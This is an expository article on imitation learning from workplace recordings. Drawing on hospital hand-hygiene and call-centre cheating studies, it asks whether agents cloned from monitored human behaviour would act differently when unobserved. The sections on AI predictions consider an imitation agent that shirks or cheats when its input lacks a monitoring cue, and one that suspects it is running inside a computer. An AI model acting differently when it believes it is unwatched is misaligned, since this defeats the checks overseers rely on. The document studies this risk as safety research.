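# Imitations trained on observed behaviour and the gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct

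## What an imitation copies, and why it matters who was watching

In imitation learning, developers collect records of people doing a task and train an AI model to act as those people did, without writing rules for the task or scoring the model's attempts. Some of these records now come from ordinary office work. In April 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, began installing software on its US employees' computers that logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional snapshots of the screen, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Meta wanted the recordings to train software agents, programs that operate a computer and finish work tasks on their own.

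Suppose an employee handles expense claims in an office where software records the work. The employee knows the software is running and opens every receipt before approving a claim. On a quiet afternoon with no recording, the same employee might approve some claims without reading them. The company then trains an agent on the recordings and leaves it to process claims overnight, with nobody looking. It is not obvious from the recordings whether the agent will open every receipt or skip some, as the employee might have done when unrecorded.

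The employee in this example is the *demonstrator*, the person whose recorded behaviour an AI system learns from. The agent is the *imitation*, a system trained to act as the demonstrator would in the same situation. *Deployment* is the use of the imitation on real work after training and testing. *Monitored conduct* is what people do when they believe someone may check, and *unmonitored conduct* is what they do when they believe nobody will. *The gap* is the difference between a person's monitored and unmonitored conduct on the same task.

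### How behavioural cloning works

Behavioural cloning is the simplest imitation method and, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), the earliest. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) credits it to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and by Bain and Sammut in 1995. The developer records situations and actions, fits a model that predicts the action from the situation, and then lets the model act on its predictions. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it published the whole procedure for a software agent.

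Their recording tool runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer and captures the screen, the mouse and the keyboard. A single task can produce thousands of tiny events, so the software combines a run of key presses into one typed string and reduces a mouse movement to its start and end. It then pairs each action with a picture of the screen from just before. In a picture from the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, and a model could learn to find the button by looking for the pointer. The software therefore uses an earlier frame, from before the mouse began to move. The dataset holds 22,625 tasks in this form, averaging 18.6 steps each.

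The next step is ordinary statistical fitting. For each recorded pair of a situation *s* and an action *a*, the model gives some probability G(a | s) to the action the person took. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the basic version, in which training adjusts the model to make the sum of −log G(a | s) over all the pairs as small as possible. The penalty is small where the model gave the person's action a high probability and large where it gave a low one. Suppose demonstrators met the same claim screen 100 times, opened the receipt 90 times and approved the claim unread 10 times. The penalty is then lowest when the model gives 90% to opening the receipt and 10% to approving unread. The sum does not depend on which action was right, so a model that draws its actions from these predictions will repeat the lapse about as often as the demonstrators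 did.

In deployment the agent takes a screenshot, predicts an action, performs it, and repeats until it predicts that the task is finished. When it reaches a screen that no demonstrator saw, the model has little relevant training data, so its next action is more likely to be a poor one. A poor action tends to lead to a screen even less like those in the demonstrations. For this reason, *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls plain cloning an unreliable way to run a whole task.

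Working systems do much more than copy recorded behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained directly on their recorded pairs, the result completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. Their largest model, which also learned from reasoning that another AI model wrote for each step, averaged 45.0% on an updated version of the test. The model that wrote the reasoning also flagged steps in the recordings that it judged wrong or redundant, and training skipped them. So the agent learned from an edited version of what people did, with some of their mistakes removed.

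### Why some researchers prefer imitation to a goal

The main alternative to imitation is to give a system a goal. The developer defines a reward, a number that measures success, and the system searches for behaviour that maximises it. For many tasks, it is easier to provide a good example than to define a good reward, which is itself a practical reason to use demonstrations. AI safety researchers see another reason, which is that a search for high reward can end in behaviour that nobody intended, while an imitation is trained to reproduce ordinary human behaviour.

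Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, described a bold version of the idea in a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. A group of people would live in a house with a computer, which would show them images, videos and other material and record what they typed in response. A learning algorithm would work out the household's *policy*, the rule that links what its members see to what they do. Once the developers were satisfied, they would freeze the policy and run many copies of it at much faster than human speed. Cohen asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI of another kind. In the comments, he also sketched a version that hands the decision back to the real people whenever the system estimates that it would learn a lot from their answer, which would mostly happen in unfamiliar circumstances.

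Cole Wyeth gives a different reason in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*. An AI that serves a person's values must have a detailed model of that person and care about what the model describes. Wyeth thinks the caring is surprisingly hard to get exactly right. An imitation only has to run the model, because a good enough model of a person already acts on that person's values. Wyeth's argument requires the model to keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitation would very likely not cause human extinction, but an agent that is safe in that sense could still approve expense claims without reading them.

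These proposals share a standard of success, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes as events unfolding much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. The standard does not specify whether an imitation should match how the demonstrator acts under observation or alone, and the two may differ. This matters for Cohen's household, whose members would know that the computer kept everything they typed. Cohen suggests choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Their behaviour probably changes less under observation than most people's, but it may still change.

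### Employers, employees and checks

Economists have studied the human side of this for decades as the *principal–agent problem*. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it can only partly see. Standard examples are shareholders and a chief executive, or an employer and an employee. The economists' agent is usually a person and has no connection with software agents, so "employer" and "employee" are clearer here. An employer cannot see everything an employee does, so it pays for checks, traditionally supervisors and spot audits. ABC News reported in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026) that employers increasingly use technology to track their workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications.

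Checks cost money, and in most jobs much of the work goes unchecked. This leaves room for *shirking*, which means doing less than was agreed, or cheating, when it is unlikely to be discovered. An employee who cares only about personal gain and the risk of a penalty will shirk more as checks become rarer. Employers have tools besides checking. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued that a firm may pay above the going rate so that its employees have a job worth keeping. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) recounts that Bengt Holmström worked out in the late 1970s how a contract should tie pay to whatever information bears on performance. Holmström later extended the theory to jobs with many tasks, only some of which the employer observes. That case resembles the claims office, where a manager can easily count approved claims but cannot easily tell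 whether anyone read the receipts.

The *audit rate* is the share of actions that someone checks, and *perceived monitoring* is how likely a person thinks it is that an action will be checked. A hidden audit raises the audit rate without changing perceived monitoring, while a dummy camera raises only perceived monitoring. People can only respond to what they perceive, so their conduct should depend on perceived monitoring.

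A learning algorithm has access to neither quantity unless it shows up in the data. The recording contains the screen and the click, but not the employee's guess about who might look at them later. It can also contain a *monitoring cue*, which is anything in the recorded situation that reveals whether someone is watching, such as a visible auditor or a speed camera. A banner on the screen announcing a quality review would be a cue, but a supervisor standing behind the chair would not, because the screen recorder cannot capture the room.

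The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed. It is named after the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric plant in Cicero, Illinois, where researchers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 and reported that output rose. The evidence from the plant is poor, because the claim about lighting turned out to be false and a follow-up study of six women had no control group. Better studies are needed to establish whether observation changes behaviour in each job, and by how much.

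The effect also makes unmonitored conduct hard to record. William Labov described this problem in linguistics, where researchers want to know how people talk when nobody is systematically observing them, but can only find out through systematic observation. Developers who want recordings of unwatched work face much the same problem, at least if they tell people about the recording. Wang and colleagues did tell their demonstrators, who signed consent forms and could review and edit a recording before sending it in. The project then checked and graded every task by hand. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a selection bias, because people who disliked the terms did not take part.

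Some demonstrators have an audience in mind from the start. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes an agent trained on 39,000 YouTube videos of people using computers, and it presents tutorials as a main source of what the agent learned. People who make tutorials are teaching, and teaching changes how they act. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first written in 2016) measured this in two experiments with about 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know the goal, would do after seeing their route. Participants with a partner chose the route that revealed the goal more often, on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

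The second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and some that carried a penalty. Participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it to someone wandered across several safe colours and even walked in loops where two safe colours met. A standard algorithm that infers goals from behaviour learned more from these demonstrations than from the efficient routes. A behavioural clone, which copies actions without inferring what the tiles are worth, would learn to walk in loops. Nobody in these experiments was checking for misconduct, so the result concerns a different influence from the fear of being checked. Still, it means that a recording made for a learner can differ from everyday work in more ways than extra diligence.

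### Three predictions

There are three plausible answers to what the expense agent will do at night.

One possibility is that the restraint the employee showed while being watched carries over to the agent when it is unmonitored. The recordings show the employee opening receipts, and the agent still opens receipts when no one is watching. This requires that the end of monitoring does not change the agent's behaviour, either because nothing in its input reveals that monitoring has ended or because training gave it no tendency to act on such a sign.

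Another prediction is that the imitation shirks. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions should come to approximate the process that produces them, including planning. Krueger's concern was more general, about systems that plan, but if an employee's diligence depends on how likely a check is, that dependence is part of the process too. The prediction holds only if the imitation has learned how such people act when they think nobody will check, and responds to its own deployment as one of those situations. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen accepted something close to this, namely that if unusual observations would lead real people to suspect they were running inside a computer, an accurate imitation of them would come to suspect it too.

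The remaining possibility is that the imitation works carefully on some claims and carelessly on others, and that no one can tell from the recordings which claims it will handle carelessly. This would require a deployment so unlike the recorded situations that the recordings no longer determine what the imitation does. That is plausible, because behavioural cloning is known to do badly on unfamiliar screens, and an office at night with no colleagues, no messages and a thousand claims in the queue may be unfamiliar too. What a learner can infer from records of watched work depends above all on whether they contain a monitoring cue.

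It would be natural to try to choose among these answers by measuring how much people slacken when nobody is watching. That measures the demonstrator's gap, and the imitation's gap is a separate quantity:

- The demonstrator's gap is the share of receipts the employee opens when expecting a check, minus the share the employee opens when expecting none.
- The imitation's gap is the share of receipts the agent opens when its input contains a monitoring cue, minus the share it opens when the cue is absent.

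The gap in the demonstrators' behaviour and the gap in the agent's can differ, and either can be large while the other is zero. An employee who would act very differently unwatched, but who was always observed at work, may produce an agent with no gap. An agent built on a language model has also learned from many texts about people who behave differently when watched, so it might show a gap that its demonstrators did not have. A gap of zero does not always mean that the agent behaves well, since an agent that opens 60% of receipts with or without the cue has no gap, and neither does one that opens 98% in both cases. A hospital can measure how much less often its staff clean their hands when no observer is in sight and still not know what a system trained on recordings of those staff would do. To find out, it would have to run the trained system with and without the cue.

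## Hospital hand hygiene with and without a visible observer

Hospitals have measured the gap more directly than most employers because they can count the same act with and without a person watching. The World Health Organization lists five moments at which staff should clean their hands, including before touching a patient and after contact with body fluids. Traditionally, an auditor stands on the ward and records how often staff do so, and hospitals call the resulting percentage *compliance*. The method's weakness is that staff can usually see the auditor. Electronic dispensers provide a comparison because they log every push of the lever, whether or not an auditor is present.

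### What the dispensers recorded

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) reports eight months of dispenser data from two transplant wards in Toronto. The monitoring system also tracked the hospital's auditors, so the researchers knew which dispensers an auditor could see. Hallway dispensers in view of an auditor were used 3.75 times an hour each, compared with 1.48 for those out of view at the same time. The dispensers in view had been used 1.07 times an hour in the week before.

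These comparisons rule out some simple explanations. If auditors had arrived at busy times, the dispensers out of their sight should have been busy too. If they had favoured busy corridors, the dispensers within their sight should have shown high counts a week earlier. The timing also suggests that the auditors' presence caused the increase, since the rate was still 1.50 in the few minutes before they arrived. However, the study included only twelve audits, according to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014). The auditors did not announce themselves, but they wore white lab coats.

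Srigley and colleagues found no significant change in hand hygiene inside patient rooms, where auditors seldom went. Staff seem to have responded much more to seeing an auditor than to knowing that an audit was under way somewhere on the ward.

In *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Hagel, Reischke and colleagues, 2015), a medical student sat in four-bed rooms of an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany, for two hours at a time. She told the two nurses in charge of each room that she was observing hand hygiene. Dispensers in the rooms logged about 21 uses per room an hour during these 48 audits, and about 8 an hour during the other six hours of the same shifts.

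The student recorded compliance of only 51%. Hagel and colleagues estimated from her notes that each patient's care required about 11 hand cleanings an hour. On that basis, compliance estimated from the dispenser counts was 45% while she was in the room and less than 20% while she was away.

The staff in Jena knew that the dispensers electronically counted each use, so they knew they were being monitored even when no observer was present. They still cleaned their hands less often than they did with a person in the room. The dispensers did not record who had pushed the lever, though, and a system that identified each nurse might have had a stronger effect.

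One problem with the Jena comparison is that the other six hours of a shift may involve less work. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) avoided this by comparing the same rooms at the same time of day. A student openly observed two rooms of another German intensive care unit on ten mornings, and mornings without her served as the control. Between 7 and 8 a.m., staff cleaned their hands 2.56 times per patient with the student there and 1.37 times without her. That is nearly double, though a smaller effect than in Jena or Toronto.

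Rahe and colleagues concluded that the 70% compliance the student saw corresponded to about 53% on an ordinary morning, using a drop of 24% when the student was absent. But over the full observation sessions, they report 3.9 cleanings per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without. That is a drop of a third, which would put ordinary compliance at about 47%.

### Observers whom staff did not recognise

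Dispenser counts don't show whether a nurse or a surgeon used the dispenser, so researchers have compared professions using covert observers, who look like ordinary members of the team. In *Do physicians clean their hands?*, Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues (2016) placed two students on clinical rotations in an 800-bed Canadian hospital. The students moved on after a week at most so that nobody would work out what they were recording. They saw staff clean their hands at 50.0% of 1,597 opportunities. Over the same period, the hospital's known auditors reported hand cleaning at 83.7% of 3,309 opportunities.

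| Group | Known auditors | Covert observers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 85.8% | 45.1% | 40.7 |
| Physicians | 73.2% | 54.2% | 19.0 |
| General medicine | 85.0% | 58.9% | 26.1 |
| Surgery | 91.0% | 45.7% | 45.3 |
| Emergency | 73.8% | 43.9% | 29.9 |

In the auditors' figures, nurses did much better than physicians, and the hospital had already run a campaign to improve the physicians' hand hygiene. In the covert figures, physicians did somewhat better than nurses. Surgery was the best of the three services in the audits but barely ahead of the emergency department in the covert figures. A hospital therefore cannot correct its audit figures by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap between audited and covert figures differs between groups and can reverse their order.

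Kovacs-Litman and colleagues suggest that nurses spot auditors more easily than physicians do, because nurses stay on one ward while physicians rotate between wards. If so, the larger gap among nurses reflects a difference in perceived monitoring and is little evidence of how conscientious nurses are.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (2018), a larger study in Taiwan, found the same pattern. It matched 3,047 openly observed opportunities with covertly observed ones from the same department, occupation, location and time of day. Compliance was 78% under open observation and 55% under covert observation. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. It was 41 points in outpatient clinics and 11 in intensive care.

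The Canadian students also found that trainee physicians cleaned their hands about as often when the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, was present (55.5% of the time) as when the attending was absent (56.8%). But trainees cleaned their hands far more often when the attending did so (79.5%) than when the attending did not (18.9%).

Kovacs-Litman and colleagues interpret this as role modelling. Some of the association may come from the patients, since an infectious patient gives everyone in the room a reason to clean their hands. In either case, a superior's presence did not have the same effect as an auditor's, perhaps because trainees did not expect the attending to check their hands. A recording of the trainees without the attending would lack one of the best predictors of what they did.

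### How long the effect lasts

Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, studied what happens to hand hygiene after an auditor leaves. On two transplant wards in Toronto, electronic monitoring logged 365,674 hand cleanings out of 911,791 opportunities, or about 40%. Auditors openly visited random locations for an hour at a time. In the room nearest the auditor, the rate was 9.86 cleanings an hour, compared with 3.98 otherwise, and the increase was smaller further away. Some of the increase appeared in the partial hours on either side of the visit, but none remained beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

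Rahe and colleagues report that the improvement ended even sooner, with staff returning to their earlier level of hand hygiene as soon as the student finished. Their hourly counts could have missed a lag of several minutes, so the two results are compatible. Visits left no lasting improvement in either hospital.

The effect can also fade while the observer is still in the room. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, studied clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They interviewed patients about the care they had just received, including patients seen before the research team arrived, which provided a baseline without an observer. Quality was steady before the team came, rose by 13 percentage points when it arrived, and then declined, returning to about its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations.

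For *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008), a doctor from the research team sat in on consultations and ticked off each question and examination in the national protocol that the clinician carried out. The team told the clinicians that the research would not affect them in any way. Unobserved colleagues at the same facilities showed neither the initial rise nor the later fall, which suggests that tiredness does not explain the decline.

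Leonard and Masatu think that the arrival of a fellow doctor made clinicians feel judged, and that the feeling wore off because the visitor gave no feedback and had no power over them. The clinicians probably came to think the observation mattered less. Perceived monitoring does not fully explain the change, because they could see the observer throughout.

In a later study, *Changing health care provider performance through measurement* (2017), Leonard and Masatu measured the work of 96 clinicians repeatedly over ten weeks. Care improved at once. The improvement lasted longer than in their earlier study and was still present up to 18 months later. But this time the team also gave the clinicians information and encouragement, so the study does not show that observation alone has a lasting effect.

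A long covert recording may begin with unmonitored conduct and end with monitored conduct, the reverse of what may happen in a long open one. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* limited its covert sessions to 15 minutes because earlier work had indicated that compliance tends to rise after about that long, possibly because staff begin to suspect they are being watched. In an interview for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a hospital employee described a nurse who saw the auditors come in and went to warn colleagues: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Student observers went unrecognised for about a month.

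The closest comparison with computer work is *How we browse* (Lut, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which recorded the web browsing of 31 people, mostly students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, for 14 days. The participants had installed the recording software themselves and knew what it was for. Lut and colleagues expected them to be most aware of it in the first week, but found no significant difference between the two weeks in how much people browsed or what kinds of site they visited. Only two participants said they had changed their behaviour.

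The study has no data from before the software was installed, so it can't show that recording made no difference. Lut and colleagues note that people may never have changed their behaviour, or may have been equally guarded for the whole fortnight. Either could explain the result. They add that people may already feel so observed online that one more recorder hardly matters. Participants could also switch the software off before visiting sites they wanted to keep private. The tests could easily have missed a moderate change, because there were so few participants and their activity varied enormously.

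### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Dispensers count every push of the lever, no matter who pushes it. Hagel and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may have used theirs, and *Measurement of patient hand hygiene in multiorgan transplant units* (2014) tracked 279 patients using dispensers. This makes the totals less reliable, but there is no obvious reason why visitors and patients would clean their hands more often just when an auditor appeared. Rahe and colleagues also limited their comparison to early mornings, when few visitors come.

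Staff could also have pushed the lever for show, when they had no need to clean their hands. Hagel and colleagues could check this because their student noted the occasion for each cleaning she saw. Fewer than 5% of these cleanings happened outside the World Health Organization's listed moments for hand hygiene.

Observation times are a more serious problem for studies that compare known and covert observers. In the Taiwan study, the known observers chose their own dates and times. The covert observers earned $0.30 for every opportunity they reported, which gave them a reason to favour busy periods, when compliance tends to be lower. The researchers matched the two sets of observations by time of day, but that would not remove differences in how busy the ward was. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore come from differences in when the observers watched.

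An intensive care unit in São Paulo used the same kind of electronic system to measure compliance with and without human observers present, with infrared sensors that also detected opportunities for hand hygiene. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that the system recorded 70.6% compliance while human observers were also counting and 40.3% across 26,421 opportunities when they were absent. The second figure includes nights, so this comparison is imperfect too, but it does not depend on two groups of people judging the same behaviour alike, and the gap is still about 30 points.

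There is less agreement on what makes the gap large. A 2024 review, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, lists low ordinary compliance as one factor. An earlier study by Kohli and colleagues, summarised by Hagel and colleagues, found the opposite. Under observation, compliance rose from 79% to 98% in a unit where it was ordinarily high, but only from 40% to 47% in a unit where it was low. Staff who rarely clean their hands have more room to improve, but they may also care less about what an observer thinks.

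Some forms of observation have little effect. In *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016) examined whether health workers in Tanzania followed malaria guidelines more closely on days when interviewers questioned patients as they left. They found some sign of a modest improvement. An interviewer outside the building is less conspicuous than a doctor sitting in on the consultation.

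Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original data from the lighting experiments at the Hawthorne plant, which researchers had believed lost. Their reanalysis, *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), showed that the data did not support the claim about lighting. The experimenters had changed the lighting on Sundays, and output rose on Mondays even in weeks when the lighting stayed the same. Levitt and List did find subtler patterns that could reflect an effect of being studied.

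Psychologists have also tested whether a picture of eyes is enough to change behaviour. Northover and colleagues combined the experiments on generosity in *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017) and found no overall effect. In *Do 'Watching Eyes' Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (2019), Dear, Dutton and Fox found that the pictures reduced conduct such as littering and theft by about a third. The hospital results do not depend on the factory data or the pictures. The wards had a real observer, and staff had reason to think that the observer was recording what they did.

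### When a recording captures ordinary conduct

Much of the difference between the hospital figures is explained by whether staff could see the observer. Staff changed their behaviour near an auditor they could see, but changed it less or not at all in other rooms. The observer's identity also mattered. In the hospital that Rahe and colleagues studied, a student measured 70% compliance, while a well-known hygiene specialist had measured between 80% and 85% over the years.

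A visible observer can lose influence within about 15 patients, as happened with the Tanzanian clinicians, so the length of a recording matters. A developer who wants ordinary conduct might therefore discard the start of every recording. That would help only if people do relax, and nobody can tell from the later recordings alone whether they have. Leonard and Masatu could tell because they had also asked patients about their care before the team arrived.

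The third influence is what people have at stake, including their own safety. The covert student observers in Canada saw staff clean their hands 74.8% of the time with patients under isolation precautions and 47.0% of the time with other patients. Staff were also more likely to clean their hands after touching a patient, when they might have picked up germs, than before. They had a reason to be careful that did not depend on an auditor. However, in the Taiwanese study the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance did not differ significantly across the moments when staff should clean their hands, though one might expect it to be smaller where carelessness endangers the worker.

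Concern for professional reputation also affects how people behave when observed, and it sometimes leads them to do less. Leonard and Masatu found that most clinicians ordered more laboratory tests when the research team first arrived, but clinicians at one organisation ordered fewer, and the number rose again as the team stayed. Doctors on the team had already suspected that many of this organisation's tests, which patients paid for, were unrelated to the patients' symptoms. A manager later explained that the organisation had asked for extra tests to catch undetected illnesses. The clinicians apparently did not want a fellow doctor to see them ordering so many. An imitation trained only on the first few consultations would learn to order fewer tests than clinicians at that organisation usually do, and more than most clinicians elsewhere usually do.

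Rahe and colleagues found that observation affected whether staff cleaned their hands but hardly changed how much sanitiser they used each time. Staff used about 2.9 ml per cleaning with the student present and 2.8 ml without her. The researchers suggest that pressing the lever two or three times takes about a second and soon becomes automatic. In office work, too, observation may affect whether someone opens a receipt more than how they move the mouse to do it.

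The dispensers probably captured nearly ordinary conduct because staff had worked alongside them for months and had little to fear from the counts. Software that records a named employee's screen is just as easy to forget, but the employee may have more to lose. If employees think a manager might look at the recordings, even months of data may contain mostly monitored conduct. Their work may change if they gradually decide that nobody looks, and the recordings may not show when that happened.

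## A call-centre experiment that varied how much checking workers noticed

In the hospital studies, staff could see whether an auditor was there. Office workers more often have to guess how likely it is that someone will check their work later. In June 1994, without telling its employees, a telephone fundraising company in the United States made its checks appear to become rarer, and at one call centre to stop, while it was checking more often than before. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analysed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*.

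### How the job rewarded invented pledges

The company ran 16 call centres, whose employees phoned people and asked them to pledge money to non-profit organisations. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. They earned a base salary plus a bonus that depended on how many pledges they reported. Donations took weeks or months to arrive, and the company paid the bonus without waiting for them. Its computer system could not link a donation to the employee who had won it, and the chief executive thought it wrong for employees to lose pay when a donor failed to follow through. An employee who reported a made-up pledge would therefore usually still collect the bonus.

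To limit this, the company phoned some of the donors back within hours. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Employees learned when they joined that the company made call-backs, but not how many. At the end of each week, they and their supervisors heard how many of their pledges had failed the check, and the company deducted those pledges from the bonus. A few failures brought no serious punishment, but an unusually large number could eventually lead to an employee's dismissal.

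A pledge could fail a check because the employee had cheated or because the donor had changed their mind, so the company sorted the failures. It counted a pledge as *suspicious* if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied having pledged or said they had only wanted information. If the person had pledged but now wanted to cancel, the company attributed the failure to bad luck.

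The sorting is imperfect, since a donor who regrets a pledge may find it easier to deny making it than to cancel it. But an invented pledge would rarely be counted as a cancellation, so cancellations are a useful comparison. If more pledges were failing because donors were reluctant, cancellations should have risen along with suspicious pledges, whereas if employees were inventing pledges, only suspicious pledges should have risen.

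Cheating apparently raised employees' pay. Those with one suspicious pledge in the week the experiment began earned about $41 (about 5%) more a month than similar employees with none.

### Checks that employees could not see

Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had cut its call-backs from 25% of pledges to 15% and then 10%. It then cut them to 5% at twelve call centres and used the savings to raise them to 25% at the other four. At those four, it passed on only some of the results, chosen at random, to employees and supervisors. The *noticed rate* in the table is the share of pledges whose check could show up in an employee's weekly report.

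| Call centre | Noticed rate, weeks 45–59 | Noticed rate, weeks 60–67 | Noticed rate, weeks 68–74 | Real rate from week 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10% | 2% | 0% | 25% |
| Site B | 10% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| Site C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Site D | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Twelve others | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An employer that stops checking normally also stops learning what its employees do. In this experiment, though, the company could still see a quarter of the pledges at Site D during weeks when employees there heard of no failures. Supervisors did not know about the experiment either, so they had no reason to warn employees or watch them more closely.

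Employees had to work out for themselves that anything had changed, so the noticed rate is not the same as perceived monitoring. Nagin and colleagues give the example of someone who reports 120 genuine pledges and 4 invented ones in a week. They calculate that, at a noticed rate of 10%, this person has a 25% chance of a week without deductions, so one such week is weak evidence that checks have become rarer. The chance that three such colleagues would all avoid deductions is under 2%, so if they compared their results and found that none had a deduction, they would have good reason to think that checks had become rarer.

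This example assumes that 8% of genuine pledges look suspicious when checked, but in the company's records, suspicious pledges of every kind made up only about 2% of verified pledges. At 2%, the chance of a week without deductions is about 50% for one employee and 13% for all three. Most employees would then have needed more weeks, or more colleagues, to be confident. Those who invented the most pledges could have noticed soonest, because they would have expected the most deductions.

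### What happened when the reports stopped

Across the company's weekly records, the ratio of suspicious pledges to verified ones was about 0.03 higher after a week with a noticed rate of zero than after a week at 25%. That is a large increase, since the average ratio was only 0.02. Employees at Site D responded to the checks they noticed, so they cheated more even though the company was checking more than twice as many pledges as before.

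Cheating rose sharply only when the noticed rate fell to zero. At the four experimental sites, the ratio was 0.006 to 0.008 higher at noticed rates of 2%, 5% and 10% than at 25%, with almost no difference among the three lower rates. Nagin and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overestimate small chances of a bad outcome but recognise a zero chance accurately. Rare checks may therefore deter far more cheating than no checks, provided that people notice them.

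The company also supplied counts for individual employees. The researchers had surveyed 156 people at the four sites just before the reports changed, which let them track those people individually. Employees first saw the altered reports at the end of week 61, so week 62 was their first chance to respond.

| Call centre | Noticed rate | Suspicious, week 61 | Suspicious, week 62 | Cancelled, week 61 | Cancelled, week 62 |
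|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2% | 32 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Site B | 5% | 41 | 54 | 24 | 28 |
| Site C | 10% | 17 | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| Site D | 0% | 81 | 124 | 40 | 27 |

At Site D, suspicious pledges rose by half while cancellations fell by a third, which points to cheating rather than unreliable donors. But suspicious pledges also rose at Site C, where the noticed rate had not changed, so a single week's totals are weak evidence.

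The differences were more striking within Site D, where 21 of the 39 employees surveyed had at least one suspicious pledge in week 61 that the company found but did not tell them about. Those 21 averaged 5.3 suspicious pledges in week 62, compared with 0.7 for the other 18. But employees who had a cancellation in week 61 that they were not told about had fewer cancellations in week 62 than their colleagues did.

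Across the four sites, each unreported suspicious pledge in week 61 was associated with 1.27 more suspicious pledges from the same employee in week 62. This can't all be attributed to getting away with one, because an employee who cheats habitually would invent pledges in both weeks without learning anything in between. Suspicious pledges that the company did report had no clear relationship with the following week's conduct, which suggests that habit is not the full explanation. But this comparison is weak because there were probably only about 20 reported pledges.

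Including the later weeks gives better evidence and lowers the figure from 1.27 to about 0.5. Nagin and colleagues think the most responsive employees quickly discovered that nobody seemed to be checking, so they learned little from further missing reports. The figure falls to 0.15 when the analysis compares employees only with themselves in other weeks. That estimate is probably too low, because call-backs to a quarter of donors give only a rough count of each employee's inventions. Using the rates of noticed checking that the company assigned largely avoids this problem and gives 0.68. This is the best estimate of the missing reports' effect, but it depends on only four call centres.

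By chance, the company had apparently assigned the zero rate to Site D, the site that already had the most cheating. In week 61, before anyone could have noticed a missing report, the surveyed employees there had about two suspicious pledges each, compared with fewer than one each at the other three sites.

The second phase helps to separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the sites. When the noticed rate at Site D went back up to 10%, the 95th percentile of suspicious pledges per employee fell from 9.8 a week to 5.5. At Site A, where the noticed rate fell to zero, the 95th percentile rose from 2.6 to 3.1, while at Site C, where the noticed rate didn't change, it fell from 3.3 to 1.3. Sites D and A both changed in the expected direction, but the response at Site A was much smaller. Switching off the reports probably has its largest effect where many people are already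 willing to cheat.

### Three accounts of restraint

Economists often assume that employees are *rational cheaters*, who cheat whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Nagin and colleagues compare this with two accounts from sociology and psychology. In the *conscience* account, people refrain because cheating would conflict with their idea of themselves, whatever the consequences. In the *impulse-control* account, some people give so much weight to an immediate reward that a penalty in the future hardly restrains them. The three can be written as versions of one condition, which in simplified form has an employee invent another pledge if

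b(1 − m) > d × L(m) + k

Here *b* is the bonus for a pledge and *m* is the share of pledges that the company checks, so the left-hand side is what an invented pledge earns on average after deductions. *L(m)* is the expected loss from dismissal, which is the added chance of losing the job multiplied by how much better the job is than the employee's next-best option. This loss grows with checking and is zero when the company checks nothing. *d* is the weight the employee gives to the future, and *k* is the discomfort of cheating.

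A rational cheater has a low *k* and a normal *d*. When checks stop, the expected loss disappears and the condition becomes *b* > *k*, so cheating should increase. As checks become rarer, employees with good alternative jobs should start cheating first, since they have the least to lose from dismissal.

For an employee with a strong conscience, *k* exceeds *b*, so their behaviour doesn't change when checks stop. In some versions of this account, checking may also reduce *k* if employees take close supervision as a sign that their managers expect them to cheat. Fewer checks could then mean less cheating.

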